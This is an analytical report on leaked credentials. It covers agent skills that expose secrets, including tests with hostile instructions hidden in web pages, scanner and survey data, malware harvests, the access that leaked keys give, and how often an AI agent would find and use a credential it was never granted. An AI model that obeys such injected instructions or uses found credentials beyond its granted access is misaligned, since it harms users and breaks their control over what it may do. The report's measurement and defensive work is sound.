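The 181 secrets are few for a project that had more than 200,000 GitHub stars by the time of GitGuardian's annual report. But the search would have missed any workspace whose owner chose another name, and some of the repositories it covered may have been add-ons rather than workspaces. Nobody can calculate a leak rate from the 181 without a count of public workspaces.

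### Skills that leak their users' credentials

Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, can leak secrets even if their files contain none. On many systems the scripts run directly on the user's machine, where they can read environment variables and files such as .env. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* measured how often skills expose credentials from these sources and from their own files.

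The researchers took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. A keyword search found 8,679 that mentioned credentials, and closer analysis of their text and code narrowed these to 3,156. The researchers ran these with Claude Code in isolated containers, using fake credentials that each had a unique marker so that they could trace any leak to the skill responsible. They ran each skill three times with a normal task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the content it processed, such as a command in a web page to output the API key.

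Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had shown suspicious behaviour. They judged that 907 used credentials legitimately and 520 leaked them, which is 3.1% of the original sample. Of the 520, 437 leaked credentials by accident and 83 were malicious. If the rate holds for the whole marketplace, about 5,200 of its 170,226 skills leaked credentials.

The accidental leaks fell into four groups, and some skills had more than one kind:

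| Accidental leak | Skills | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials in printed output or other responses | 352 | 1,007 |
| Credentials hardcoded in the skill | 107 | 249 |
| Credentials passed insecurely, such as on the command line | 77 | 110 |
| Credentials left in temporary files, command history and the like | 5 | 5 |

Printed output is the largest group because an agent's software captures it and adds it to the model's context, the text that the model works from. Developers often print a value while testing a script and forget to remove the line, which does little harm when the output appears only on their own screen. When an agent runs the script, the printed value enters the context. One skill for Google's office software exposed the user's access tokens this way. With a hosted model, the tokens then leave the user's machine as part of the conversation, and an attacker can plant text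 that gets the agent to repeat them when it reads that text later.

The written instructions can cause a leak too. In 16 of the 520 skills, the instructions alone could make the agent reveal credentials. In another 397, the problem was clear only when the instructions and code were read together. For example, the instructions may tell the agent to give the user's key to a script, and the script may send it to an address that isn't in the instructions.

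Ordinary scanners miss most of these leaks because they look for secrets in files. A line such as print(token) contains no secret, but it exposes one when the script runs on a user's machine. Only 107 of the 520 leaking skills had a hardcoded credential, so even a scanner with perfect recall would have found nothing in the other 413. The 107 may be too low, because the code analysis looked for credentials passed directly to a function that sends, prints or saves them. It could miss a key that the code first stored under another name.

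The study overstates how easily the leaks happen. Its abstract says that 89.6% of leaked credentials are immediately exploitable, but this is the share of skills, not credentials, that leaked something while running, and the credentials in those tests were fake. The abstract also says that most leaks happen in routine use. Yet 237 of the 520 skills leaked in at most one of three normal runs and were included because they leaked at least once when the researchers attacked them. The other 283 skills, or 1.7% of the sample, leaked in at least two of the three normal runs.

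The researchers also found signs of AI-assisted development in the commit messages of 72% of the hardcoded cases. They don't give the same figure for skills without hardcoded credentials. People who write skills for AI agents probably use AI to write code more than most developers do, so the 72% doesn't show that AI tools made these leaks more likely.

After the researchers reported the skills, the marketplace removed all 83 malicious ones, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hardcoded credentials. But more than 50 forks still contained secrets that the original projects had deleted. For leaks through printed output, the researchers recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials before the output reaches the model. This would catch an Amazon key, but would probably miss a password such as plum-Kettle-42 if a script printed it on its own.

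## Private repositories, developer machines and developers' own reports

Outside researchers can scan only what they can download. Suppose the web shop's developer keeps her repository private, pastes plum-Kettle-42 into a chat while asking a colleague for help, and leaves another copy in her terminal's command history. Scans of public GitHub, Docker Hub and live websites would miss all of these copies, but an AI agent with access to her laptop and accounts could read them all.

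Three kinds of source give a partial view of secrets in private repositories and on developers' machines. Companies that sell secret scanners can look inside their customers' repositories and chat tools, attackers sometimes steal data from developers' machines and leave it where researchers can read it, and developers can answer surveys. None of these gives a random sample, so it matters a good deal who is included in each one.

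### Customers' private repositories

GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of internal repositories in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones, which makes internal repositories about six times as likely to contain one.

For 2024, GitGuardian reported secrets in 35% of its customers' private repositories and 4.6% of public ones. The ratio is 7.6, which GitGuardian rounds to eight in the report and gives as nine on the accompanying web page. The drop in the private figure from 35% to 32.2% is weak evidence that companies are cleaning up, because GitGuardian tightened its filter for generic secrets between the two editions and the set of customers may have changed. Generic secrets made up 74.4% of the secrets in private repositories but 58% of those in public ones, so the new filter would have lowered the private figure more if GitGuardian also used it on customer data.

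GitGuardian attributes the gap to developers being less careful when they think only colleagues can see their code. The kinds of secret it found fit this explanation. In the 2024 data, generic passwords made up 24% of the generic secrets in private repositories and 9% of those in public ones, or about 18% and 5% of all secrets. But companies also write different software. Connection strings for Microsoft's SQL Server made up 10% of the specific secrets in private repositories, compared with at most about 1.2% in public ones (less than 0.5% of all secrets there).

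Size may explain even more. If each commit has the same small chance p of adding a secret, the share of repositories with at least one secret after n commits is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To raise this share from 5.6% to 32.2% without changing p, n has to be larger by a factor of:

ln(1 − 0.322) / ln(1 − 0.056) = 6.7

Company repositories could easily be that much busier. GitGuardian's totals for 2024 come to about 20 commits per public repository. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) reports 43 million commits to 75,000 repositories in one year at a large US software company, or about 570 each. The formula exaggerates the effect of size, because secrets tend to cluster in the same projects, and one company may not be typical. Still, the whole gap could arise even if developers were equally careful with public and private code. A leak rate per commit for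 private code would help settle this, but GitGuardian publishes only the rate per repository.

GitHub's push protection also differs between the two groups, since it is free for public repositories but requires a paid plan for private ones.

Customers of a scanning company could have more or fewer secrets than other companies. A company may buy a scanner because it has already had a leak, or because it is large and runs many systems, and either would raise the figure. But customers get alerts about their secrets and can block new ones, which should lower it. GitGuardian doesn't give the number of customers or internal repositories, so a few very large companies could dominate the result.

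GitGuardian scanned open GitLab servers, a sample not drawn from its customers, and found secrets in 12% of repositories. This suggests that 32.2% may be too high for companies in general. However, some of those repositories were probably public on purpose, and their owners may have kept more sensitive ones private.

### Chats and tickets

GitGuardian also scans the tools its customers use to communicate, such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. It groups all copies of a leaked secret into one incident. In 2025, 68% of incidents involved only code, 28% involved only these other tools, and 4% involved both. Scanning only code would therefore have missed 28% of the incidents.

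The 28% figure depends on which tools customers have connected, because a customer who connects only code repositories can't contribute incidents from chat. A year earlier, GitGuardian reported that the number of secrets it found in these tools was growing quickly as customers connected more of them. The share is probably higher than 28% at a company that scans everything.

The 2025 edition also gives leak rates for each tool:

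| Tool | Share with a secret | Average per customer | Implied number with a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 2.4% of channels | 1,500 channels | 36 channels |
| Confluence | 0.5% of spaces | 400 spaces | 2 spaces |
| Jira | 6.1% of tickets | 150 projects | 9 projects, if the rate is per project |

GitGuardian gives two different units for the figure in the Jira row. Its table has a rate per ticket, but its chart of the same data shows the share of "sources" with a secret, which would more naturally mean projects. If 6.1% of all tickets really contained a secret, a company with 10,000 tickets would have 610 to clean up.

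GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents found only in these tools as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. Its summary describes the former as "13% more likely" to be critical, but 13 is the gap in percentage points. The relative difference is larger:

56.7 / 43.7 = 1.30, or 30% more likely

GitGuardian suggests that people paste secrets into chats while fixing urgent problems, whereas reviewers and automatic checks catch many of the worst leaks in code. That is plausible, but the company's risk score depends partly on where a secret appears. If these ratings come from that score, a password could rank higher simply because it is in a chat. Comparing the same types of credential in both places would show whether the difference is real.

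### What the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected

In November 2025, attackers added malicious code to more than 750 packages on npm, in a campaign known as Shai-Hulud 2. The code ran as soon as a machine installed an infected package. It copied the machine's environment variables, searched the disk with TruffleHog and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories that it created with stolen tokens. GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of these repositories.

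The malware's own output listed 8.3 million occurrences of 339,000 unique strings. Many were false alarms, often from a JavaScript component that the malware had brought with it and then scanned. GitGuardian filtered the results with its own detectors and searched the environment variables again, which left 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of these secrets (11%) still worked when the company tested them. More had probably worked on the day of the attack, since some owners had revoked theirs before the test.

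*Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), from the cloud security company Wiz, covers a larger set of more than 30,000 repositories and points to a similar number. Wiz counted up to 400,000 unique strings, of which TruffleHog had verified about 10,000 (2.5%). More than half of the verified strings were login tokens that soon expire, which leaves fewer than 5,000 others.

Dividing by the number of machines gives 42 occurrences, 4.8 unique secrets and 0.54 live credentials per machine. These averages are a poor description of a typical machine, because the secrets were so unevenly spread. GitGuardian published the distribution:

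| Secrets on the machine | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 3,869 | 56% |
| 10 to 20 | 1,040 | 15% |
| 20 to 50 | 857 | 12% |
| 50 to 100 | 772 | 11% |
| More than 100 | 405 | 6% |

The company doesn't say whether the chart counts occurrences or unique secrets. Even if every machine had the lowest number in its range, the total would be about 126,000, so the chart must count some of the 33,185 unique secrets more than once. If it counts occurrences, and the machines in each range average its midpoint, the top 405 machines held about 60% of all occurrences, or roughly 440 each. The median machine had at most ten, less than a quarter of the mean.

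The averages of 4.8 and 0.54 are minimums, because a secret counts once even if it was on fifty machines. One machine can hold dozens of live credentials, so the 0.54 doesn't mean that half of the machines had one.

(In its report, GitGuardian puts the share of machines with more than ten secrets at about 30%, but its own chart gives 44%. The share with more than *twenty* is 29%, so somebody may have used the wrong threshold.)

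GitGuardian also reports that each live secret appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. The original analysis gives the same average without specifying that the copies were on one machine, and some probably weren't. When the malware found no GitHub token on a machine, it took one from an earlier victim's upload, which spread the same live token across many victims' data. Wiz adds that CI runs may have repeatedly uploaded identical results. The number of copies on a single machine may therefore be well below eight.

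### Which machines the malware reached

CI runners made up 59% of the machines, although GitGuardian presents these figures as describing developer workstations. Wiz, which inferred the type of machine from environment variables, attributes only 23% of infections to developer machines. The two companies may have treated repeated runs differently, since CI services often start a new runner for every build.

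The average probably understates how many secrets a laptop holds because it includes runners, which usually get only the credentials one job needs, while a laptop collects them for years. The malware also searched the disk in only about two thirds of cases, so some machines in the lowest range may have held secrets it missed. GitGuardian also considers its figures conservative because the malware didn't reach the folders where AI agents keep their memory.

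Other kinds of selection could make the figures too high. Two packages caused more than 60% of the infections, one from Postman, which makes a popular tool for testing APIs, and the other from AsyncAPI, a project for describing them. People who work with APIs are likely to have more API keys than most developers. The attack also peaked on the morning of 24 November and maintainers removed the main packages within hours, so a machine that installs packages for every build was much more likely to pick up the malware than a laptop whose owner updates a project once a week.

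The 6,943 machines also weren't independent cases. Cabra reports in *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* that the security company Entro traced data from more than 30,000 of the repositories to 1,195 organisations. Machines in one organisation often share secrets, and a few organisations with busy build systems could account for many of the machines.

The data are good evidence that machines used for JavaScript development and testing often hold several secrets in plain text, and that a small minority hold hundreds. They don't show the average for developers' laptops, because GitGuardian hasn't published separate figures for laptops.

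### Secrets on laptops in 2026

GitGuardian published a figure for laptops alone in 2026, when it launched a product that scans them. Early customers' laptops held 150 secrets on average, and some held thousands. The launch post doesn't state how many laptops were scanned or whether the average includes duplicates.

A few machines with very many secrets could again account for much of the average. If one laptop in twenty had 2,000 secrets, the other nineteen would need only about 53 each for the average to be 150. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* gives the same average and warns against applying it to every developer machine.

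Many of these secrets may also be stored where they should be. Private keys made up 38% of the unique secrets, according to Help Net Security, and developers who log in to servers with a private key normally keep it on their laptops. Keeping a key there isn't a mistake, as hardcoding a password in a repository is. The distinction matters less for an AI agent, which may be able to read both.

GitGuardian found about 40% of the high-risk and critical secrets in log files and the folders of AI tools. Coding agents save their prompts, commands and results. If the shop's developer asks an agent to debug her database connection, the agent may read the password plum-Kettle-42 from the environment file and leave a copy in its history. That copy stays on her disk even if she deletes the environment file, in a folder she has probably never opened.

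### What developers report

In the autumn of 2021, Krause and colleagues surveyed 109 developers, and 33 of them (30.3%) said they had experienced a leak. Fifty were freelancers recruited on Upwork, who received $25 each. The other 59 were about 1% of the 5,310 GitHub users the researchers had invited. Even a random sample of 109 would leave a range of about 22% to 39%, and people who agree to answer questions about leaks may be more or less security-conscious than those who don't.

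The result is lower than GitGuardian's data would suggest. The company found that 15% of commit authors leaked a secret in 2024. If each developer had an independent 15% chance of leaking one every year, 56% would have done so within five years, and more than half of the respondents had been developing software for longer than that. The figures could be consistent if the same people leak repeatedly, and one interviewee reported four or five leaks a year. Many developers may also never find out about their leaks, so a survey would miss them.

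To learn what causes leaks, the researchers interviewed 14 developers in the summer of 2022, all of whom had experienced one. The developers had hardcoded secrets or forgotten to list a file in .gitignore. Four of them blamed developers, especially new team members, who didn't understand the consequences. The paper gives the number who had no protection in place before the leak as three in one passage and eight in another.

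Twelve of the interviewees described a leak in a public repository and only two described one in a private repository, although GitGuardian finds secrets in private repositories much more often. This is probably because nobody tells developers about passwords in private code. GitHub had notified seven of the interviewees about a leak, four had noticed one by chance, and strangers had alerted two. Developers may also not consider a password leaked if only colleagues can see it.

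Other leaks may go unreported because developers fear blame. One respondent described a team leader who removed the whole team after a leak because he suspected one member. An interviewee dealt with a leak without telling anyone, and the researchers judged the fix insufficient. Of the 14, ten had revoked or replaced the leaked secrets, and three had done neither.

Preventing leaks takes work that developers don't always do. In the survey, 55% of respondents named keeping secrets outside the code, for example in environment variables or a secrets manager, but only 15% named scanning or similar monitoring, and 6% regular rotation. Almost all the interviewees complained about the time or cost of adopting a tool for managing secrets. Adopting one can mean rewriting existing projects and training everyone who works on them.

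### Why developers override a warning

Some developers leak secrets even after a warning, and lack of awareness can't explain those leaks. GitHub attributes a large number of breaches to well-meaning developers who expose a secret on purpose. The best evidence on why they do this comes from the software company with 75,000 repositories, which Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues call XTech to keep it anonymous.

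XTech's scanner blocks an upload when it finds a possible secret. The developer can remove the string, abandon the upload or override the warning, either once or permanently. From June 2019 to May 2020, developers responded to about 142,000 warnings:

| Response | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Removed the string | 26.2% |
| Abandoned the upload | 22.4% |
| Overrode the warning once | 44.2% |
| Overrode it permanently | 7.2% |

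Developers therefore overrode 51.4% of the warnings. The researchers then wrote to 451 developers who had done so in the previous week, with a link to the flagged string, and 113 replied:

| Answer | Developers |
|---|---|
| It was not a real credential | 50 (44%) |
| It was real, and we won't remove it | 16 (14%) |
| It was real, and we have already removed it | 16 (14%) |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 9 (8%) |
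| It was already in the code | 7 (6%) |
| Something else | 15 (13%) |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that half of the overridden warnings were false alarms. They count seven strings as false alarms because they were already in the code, but those strings could still be real secrets. At least 41 of the 113 developers (36%) acknowledged overriding a warning about a real credential. If that share applied to the whole year, about 19% of all warnings ended with a developer knowingly uploading a real credential, though many of them removed it later.

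That estimate assumes the developers who replied were typical. The survey was anonymous because people in the pilot had worried about blame, but some respondents may still have called a real secret a false alarm. Developers can also be wrong about what is harmless.

Of the 50 developers who said the flagged string was not a credential, 14 had used dummy secrets in tests and 11 had used placeholders. In four other cases, the scanner had flagged a secret's name instead of its value. Developers who had uploaded real credentials cited lack of time, projects that would never reach customers, old code that was hard to fix and the difficulty of removing a secret completely from a repository's history. Some thought the risk was low, including one who saw no reason to remove a credential that only protected a test system.

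Overriding was also less work. Developers who removed a secret needed 6.6 uploads on average before the scanner accepted their changes, while those who overrode the warning once needed 2.6. The averages may include unusual cases, such as copies of outside repositories that triggered hundreds of attempts, but they fit the complaints about time. The overrides were concentrated, with 20% of warned developers responsible for 85% of the exposed strings. The researchers couldn't tell whether these developers were careless or worked on code that needed more credentials.

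Configuration files made up 14.6% of the files that XTech scanned but 62.1% of those flagged as containing a possible secret. An AI agent is likely to open such files when it has to find out how a program connects to other systems.

XTech scans again later to catch real secrets that developers have let through, but a company can't scan repositories it doesn't know about. One developer told Krause and colleagues about a coworker who avoided the company's controls by working in a separate repository, perhaps under a personal account. In 2025, GitGuardian traced 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaks on public GitHub to developers associated with 13 consulting firms, and some were in personal repositories that the firms didn't control.

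## What access leaked credentials give

A count of live credentials doesn't show what they open, and it can include keys that have no permissions at all.

Every working key adds one to a count of live credentials, however much access it gives. Suppose the web shop's developer leaks two working keys. One can only read from the payment company's sandbox, a practice copy of the service, where a thief would find only made-up customers and charges. The other is an administrator token for her company's GitHub organisation, which would let a thief copy the company's private code, change it and lock out the owners.

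What an attacker can do with a leaked credential depends only partly on its scope. A token normally can't do more than the account behind it, so one with every permission is worth little if its owner has only a single abandoned project. A database password may work only from inside the company's network. An administrator password for a test system may also be harmless, unless the system contains a copy of real customer data.

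The access that real leaked credentials give ranges from almost none to full control of a system. The AWS key that one website owner published on purpose could do almost nothing, but one of the secrets that GitGuardian found in public OpenClaw workspaces gave full control of the cluster of machines that ran a fintech startup's software. Less common types of leak can be worse than common ones. Tokens for Artifactory, a server where companies store finished software packages, aren't among the ten most commonly leaked types, but GitGuardian found that most of the leaked ones belonged to production systems.

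Few studies measure what access leaked credentials give, because the obvious way to find out is to use them. Researchers can mostly avoid using a credential by asking the issuing service for a list of its permissions, reading the code around it, or matching it with public records.

### Permissions of GitHub and GitLab tokens

In its 2025 report, GitGuardian described the permissions of publicly leaked tokens. Of the GitLab keys, 58% had full access and 41% had read-only access. Of the GitHub tokens, 96% could write and 95% had full access to repositories. The company attributes these broad permissions to developers in a hurry, who grant every permission, intending to restrict them later, and then forget.

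Token design may matter just as much. GitHub's older personal access tokens have a single permission for reading and writing private repositories, so a developer whose program only needs to read private code has to grant write access too. GitLab offers a read-only option, and two fifths of the leaked GitLab keys used it. GitHub now also has fine-grained tokens, which let the owner choose the repositories and permissions, but they seem to be a small minority. The working GitHub tokens that GitGuardian lists from the Shai-Hulud 2 malware's data include 581 ordinary personal access tokens, 386 OAuth tokens and 104 fine-grained tokens, or about 10%.

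These percentages describe what the tokens permit. GitGuardian doesn't report how many tokens it examined or how many repositories they opened. In the study of keys on live websites, a working GitHub token gave access to 36 private repositories on average, although a few tokens from large companies could account for most of that access.

Read-only access can also lead to more. A thief who can read private repositories can search them for other credentials, which are common there.

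### 474 working GitHub App keys

A GitHub App is a program that works on repositories under its own identity, for example to run tests or review changes. It authenticates with a private key that looks like any other RSA key, so most scanners report the key as a generic secret.

Finding out what access such a key gives takes several steps, which Ayrey describes for a leak at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The tester first needs the App's ID number, which in that case was in a separate settings file. The tester then writes a short login message containing the ID, signs it with the key, and sends the signed message to GitHub. If the signature matches the public key on record, GitHub accepts the message, and the tester can look up the App's permissions.

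*Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 GitGuardian started with more than 500,000 leaked RSA keys and kept the 4,802 that appeared in a GitHub context alongside an App ID. Of these, 474 still worked, and they belonged to 440 different Apps.

| What the App could do | Apps | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Read private repository content | about 317 | 72% |
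| Write to repositories | 207 | 47% |
| Control workflows (automatic build and test jobs) | 98 | 22% |
| Administer an organisation | 44 | 10% |
| Administer a company's own CI runners | 40 | 9% |

More than a quarter of these Apps couldn't read any private code, and one in ten could administer an organisation, so a count of working keys doesn't measure how much access those keys give.

The 474 working keys are about 10% of those tested. Owners had not necessarily revoked the other 90%, because a private key found near an App ID may belong to something else. The search may also have missed keys whose App ID was in a different file, as at CISA. GitHub App keys never expire, so they work until somebody deletes them.

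The number of Apps is a poor guide to the number of organisations at risk, because some Apps have far more installations than others. About 59% of the Apps, or 260, had only one installation, which suggests they were internal tools that their owners had forgotten. Access Tokens for GitHub Actions had about 300 installations, with rights to change code and administer organisations, so it reached more organisations than those 260 Apps combined. Its key leaked in January 2024, and its maintainer replaced the key only after GitGuardian contacted them.

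Narrow permissions can still be dangerous if they apply to a sensitive repository. One leaked key belonged to an App that could write to two private repositories connected with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One appears to link the agency's code to its systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and GitGuardian believes a thief could have used it to run programs on those systems. GitGuardian didn't touch the repository, so this is an inference. It reported the key on 4 September 2026, and the agency's credentials stopped working two weeks later.

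### Finding the database behind a password

Listing a database's permissions requires logging in. But a program that uses a database password also needs the server's address, so the address is often in the same code. *AssetHarvester* (Basak, English and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds the address and pairs it with the password.

The researchers needed known pairs of secrets and database servers to test the tool on. From SecretBench, they took the 188 repositories with Python code and selected 2,114 candidate secrets for four kinds of database. Two researchers then read the code to find the server for each candidate. They found it for 1,791 but not for the other 323, or 15%. The researchers also emailed 100 of the developers who had committed the secrets, and all 27 who replied agreed with the pairing.

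In a random sample of 100 pairs, the password and the address were in the same string in 54 cases, as in a typical connection string. In another 20 they were in separate strings on one line, and in 19 they were on different lines of the same file. The remaining seven had them in different files. These are the hardest to pair, and the shop's code could easily be one of them:

```
# settings.py
user = "shop"
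password = "plum-Kettle-42"

# orders.py
import settings
conn = db.connect("db.example.com", settings.user, settings.password)
rows = conn.fetch("SELECT name, email FROM customers")
```

A scanner flags the password plum-Kettle-42 in settings.py, which contains no server address. AssetHarvester can look for the server with data flow analysis, which follows a value from where the code defines it to where the code uses it. The file orders.py imports the settings and passes the password to db.connect as the third argument. That call's first argument is db.example.com, so the tool pairs the password with that server. If the project also contained the address of an email server, the tool could rule it out, because the password never reaches a call that uses that address.

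The tool uses patterns for connection strings and also has some faster, approximate rules. Its precision was 97% and its recall was 90%, so it found about 1,610 of the 1,791 pairs and reported about 50 wrong ones. Data flow analysis produced no wrong pairs. The results may be somewhat worse on other code, because the researchers worked out the four location patterns from the same collection they tested the tool on, and all of the repositories contained Python.

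Many of the strings in these pairs are not real secrets, according to SecretBench's labels. SecretBench has only 1,197 real secrets outside its categories for API keys, private keys and authentication tokens. Even if all of them were database logins from the chosen repositories, at least 594 of the 1,791 pairs, or about a third, would involve strings labelled as not real.

The tool is still useful because the address can help a developer decide which warnings matter. In one of the paper's examples, a fairly complex password protects a test database that runs on the developer's own machine. In another, the password 123456 protects a customer database at a public address. A developer who saw only the passwords would probably fix the test database first, even though the customer database is more urgent.

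### Ranking passwords by what they open

Basak, Pardeshi and colleagues (2025), in *RiskHarvester*, went a step further and gave each pair a risk score:

security risk = value of the asset × ease of attack

To estimate the value, the tool reads the names of databases, tables and columns in the code. In the shop's case, it would find a table of customers with columns for names and email addresses. The tool compares the names in the code with 113 categories of data, which the researchers condensed from a list of 192 that Google uses to detect sensitive information. Each category has low, moderate or high sensitivity. For example, a person's name is moderate and a passport number is high.

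The tool estimates how easy an attack would be by looking up information about the server's address, without logging in to the database. A stranger can try a password on a server with a public address, but not on one that is reachable only from within its own network. Some addresses are placeholders or names that no longer point to a server.

The researchers illustrate the score with three sets of points, which would work like this for three databases at the shop:

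| Database | Value | Ease of attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test log at a public address | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Customer records on a private network | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Customer records at a public address | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |

In a test on the same 1,791 pairs, the tool found the database, table and column names with 95% precision and 90% recall, and valid server addresses with 96% precision and 94% recall. In a survey of 52 developers, 86% chose to remove secrets in order of score.

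The survey shows that developers are willing to follow the ranking, but it doesn't show that high-scoring passwords lead to more harm. Names in code don't reliably indicate what a database holds. A test database may have a column for passport numbers but contain only records of invented people, and a real customer table may have column names that an outsider can't interpret.

The scores also assume that the attacker starts outside the network, which is why the private customer database ranks last in the table, below a test log. An AI agent running on a developer's laptop may already be inside. If it can reach all three servers equally easily, each should get 100 points for ease of attack, which moves the private customer database up to joint first with a score of 4,000.

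### A million private keys

A private key doesn't contain an address or its owner's name. But if a website uses the key, the matching public key appears in the site's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity to browsers.

In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026), GitGuardian and Google compared leaked private keys with public certificate logs. GitGuardian supplied the keys it had found on GitHub and Docker Hub since 2021, and Google supplied its historical copy of the logs. The researchers matched leaked keys to certificates by comparing fingerprints of their public keys.

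| Private keys | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked since 2021 | 945,560 | 100% |
| Matched to at least one certificate | 42,690 | 4.5% |
| With a certificate still valid in September 2025 | 2,622 | 0.28% |
| Seen in use on a website | 921 | 0.10% |

The figure of 2,622 is a count of keys, though GitGuardian usually describes it as a count of certificates. The keys had 4,972 valid certificates between them, but the researchers counted one per key so that renewals wouldn't inflate the result.

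The 95.5% of keys that didn't match a website certificate may still be harmful. Some belonged to tests or documentation, but others were for remote login, private networks or signing login tokens. A GitHub App key, which also wouldn't match a website certificate, could give access to hundreds of private repositories.

A key that does match gives much the same access as a leaked SSH host key. A thief can't use it to log in to the web server, but a thief who controls part of the network between a visitor and the site, such as a Wi-Fi router, can impersonate the site and read or change what the visitor sends. About 45% of the valid certificates were wildcard certificates, which cover any name directly under a domain, so a single key could let a thief impersonate both shop.example.com and mail.example.com.

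A thief could exploit at least the 921 keys seen in use, and possibly more, because an owner may install a new certificate without revoking the old one. A thief with the old key can then keep using the old certificate until it expires. Among the certificates the researchers could check only offline, about 22% differed from the one the website was currently using, which suggests that owners often replace certificates without revoking them.

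Most of these keys stop being useful over time because their certificates expire. About half of the matched keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, and 6% had one in September 2025. The maximum lifetime of a certificate is due to fall to 47 days by March 2029, which should shorten the time a leaked key is useful, but only if owners create a new key at each renewal. One leaked key in the study was used in 4,614 certificates over three years.

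Warning the owners achieved little. The researchers sent more than 4,300 emails and got 54 replies. Of nine companies they contacted through bug bounty programmes, three asked for proof that the leak mattered. The researchers then sent 2,193 certificates to the authorities that issued them, which revoked most of them within 48 hours, according to GitGuardian (2026).

The company says the campaign achieved 97% remediation. That figure apparently comes from a January 2026 check in which browser data showed 84 of the 2,622 as still valid. But the data didn't cover another 506. The researchers connected to those websites and found that 78 were also valid, which lowers the rate to 94% at most. Another 1,534 had expired by then. The authorities had probably revoked some of those first, but others would have stopped working without any campaign.

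Application keys for Laravel, a popular toolkit for building websites, give a similarly low yield. Each Laravel site has its own key, and a thief who has it can run code on some sites. Security Boulevard's *Moltbot Personal Assistant Goes Viral* summarizes a study that started with 260,000 of these keys from GitHub and found 600 vulnerable applications, or one for every 433 keys. However, 35% of the exposures came with other critical secrets, such as database logins, so a useless application key could still lead a thief to a file containing a more useful secret.

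### Google keys that gained access

The access a key gives can also grow after it leaks. For more than a decade, Google told developers that its API keys were not secrets. It instructed them to paste Maps keys into their web pages, because such a key mainly identifies the project to bill.

But each key belongs to a Google Cloud project, and by default a new key worked for every service enabled in that project. Suppose the shop's developer put a Maps key on her contact page three years ago, and last month a colleague enabled Gemini in the same project. The key then worked for Gemini too, and Google didn't warn either of them. Anyone who copied it from the page could run up a bill, exhaust the project's quota or read files that the colleague had uploaded to Gemini.

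In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon found 2,863 Google API keys that could access Gemini in the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, which is about 700 terabytes. One was on the website of a Google product. It had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and nothing on the page used AI. The researchers successfully used it to request a list of Gemini models.

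The figure of 2,863 counts keys that could access Gemini, which is more specific than a count of live keys, but it doesn't show what each project had stored there. Where nobody had uploaded files, a thief could only spend the owner's money or use up the quota. Leon doesn't give the total number of Google keys in the crawl, so the share that could access Gemini is unknown. Some of the 2,863 may have had that access from the start. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) says only that "many" began as keys for services such as Maps, and developers may have created others for Gemini and published them by mistake.

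Thieves can run up large bills with a stolen API key. A developer on Reddit reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a Gemini key being stolen, and a small business owner in Canada told Truffle Security about a $10,000 bill. These individual reports don't show how often thieves abuse such keys.

Google first called the behaviour intended, then reclassified it as a bug in December 2025 after the researchers showed that Google's own keys had the same problem. Gemini has rejected unrestricted standard keys since 19 June 2026, and Google planned to stop accepting all standard keys for Gemini by September. A new type of key, limited to Gemini by default, replaces them.

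A Maps key on a web page could therefore gain access to Gemini and lose it again without its owner doing anything. Truffle Security found 33,343 Google API keys in public code that were live when tested in late July 2026, after the June change. Any unrestricted keys among them counted as live even though they could no longer access Gemini.

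## How often an AI agent would come across a working credential

Several things have to go wrong before a leaked password gives an AI agent more access. Suppose the web shop's developer gives an agent a read-only account on the orders database and asks it to find out why a page is slow. Her .env file also contains plum-Kettle-42, the password for the shop's own account, which can change and delete orders. The agent ends up using access that she never gave it only if all six of these conditions hold:

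| Condition | Best measurement so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The secret is in files the agent can read | 32.2% of internal and 5.6% of public repositories contain one | Laptops, where the data are thin |
| The agent reads it | A few traces and test cases | A rate for ordinary tasks |
| The credential is live | 12% of secrets on open GitLab servers | Secrets that outsiders can't test |
| The agent can reach the service | Live tests, run from the researchers' own network | Tests from the agent's network |
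| The credential's scope exceeds the agent's own access | Permissions of some leaked tokens and keys | Comparison with what the agent already had |
| The agent uses it | 1 to 6 of 100 test sessions, depending on the model | A rate for ordinary use |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all six conditions hold, provided each probability is measured among cases where the earlier conditions hold. The available figures come from separate studies of different files, so they can't give an exact answer. Multiplying them may also underestimate the chance, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, an agent whose own login has just failed is more likely both to look for another password and to use it.

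Researchers usually measure the third and fourth conditions together, because a successful login shows both that a credential works and that the tester can reach the service. An agent may have more or less network access than the tester. It can reach databases that refuse outside connections if it runs inside the company's network, but it can't reach any service if it runs in a container without network access.

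### Estimates for five repositories

GitGuardian found a secret in 32.2% of its customers' internal repositories. If an agent can read five of them, and each has the same independent chance of containing a secret, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.678⁵ = 0.86, or 86%

At the public rate of 5.6%, it is 1 − 0.944⁵, or 25%.

Most of these secrets may no longer work. On open GitLab servers, 12% did. If each affected repository has exactly one secret, the chance that a given internal repository contains a live one is 0.322 × 0.12, or 3.9%. For five repositories:

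1 − 0.961⁵ = 0.18, or 18%

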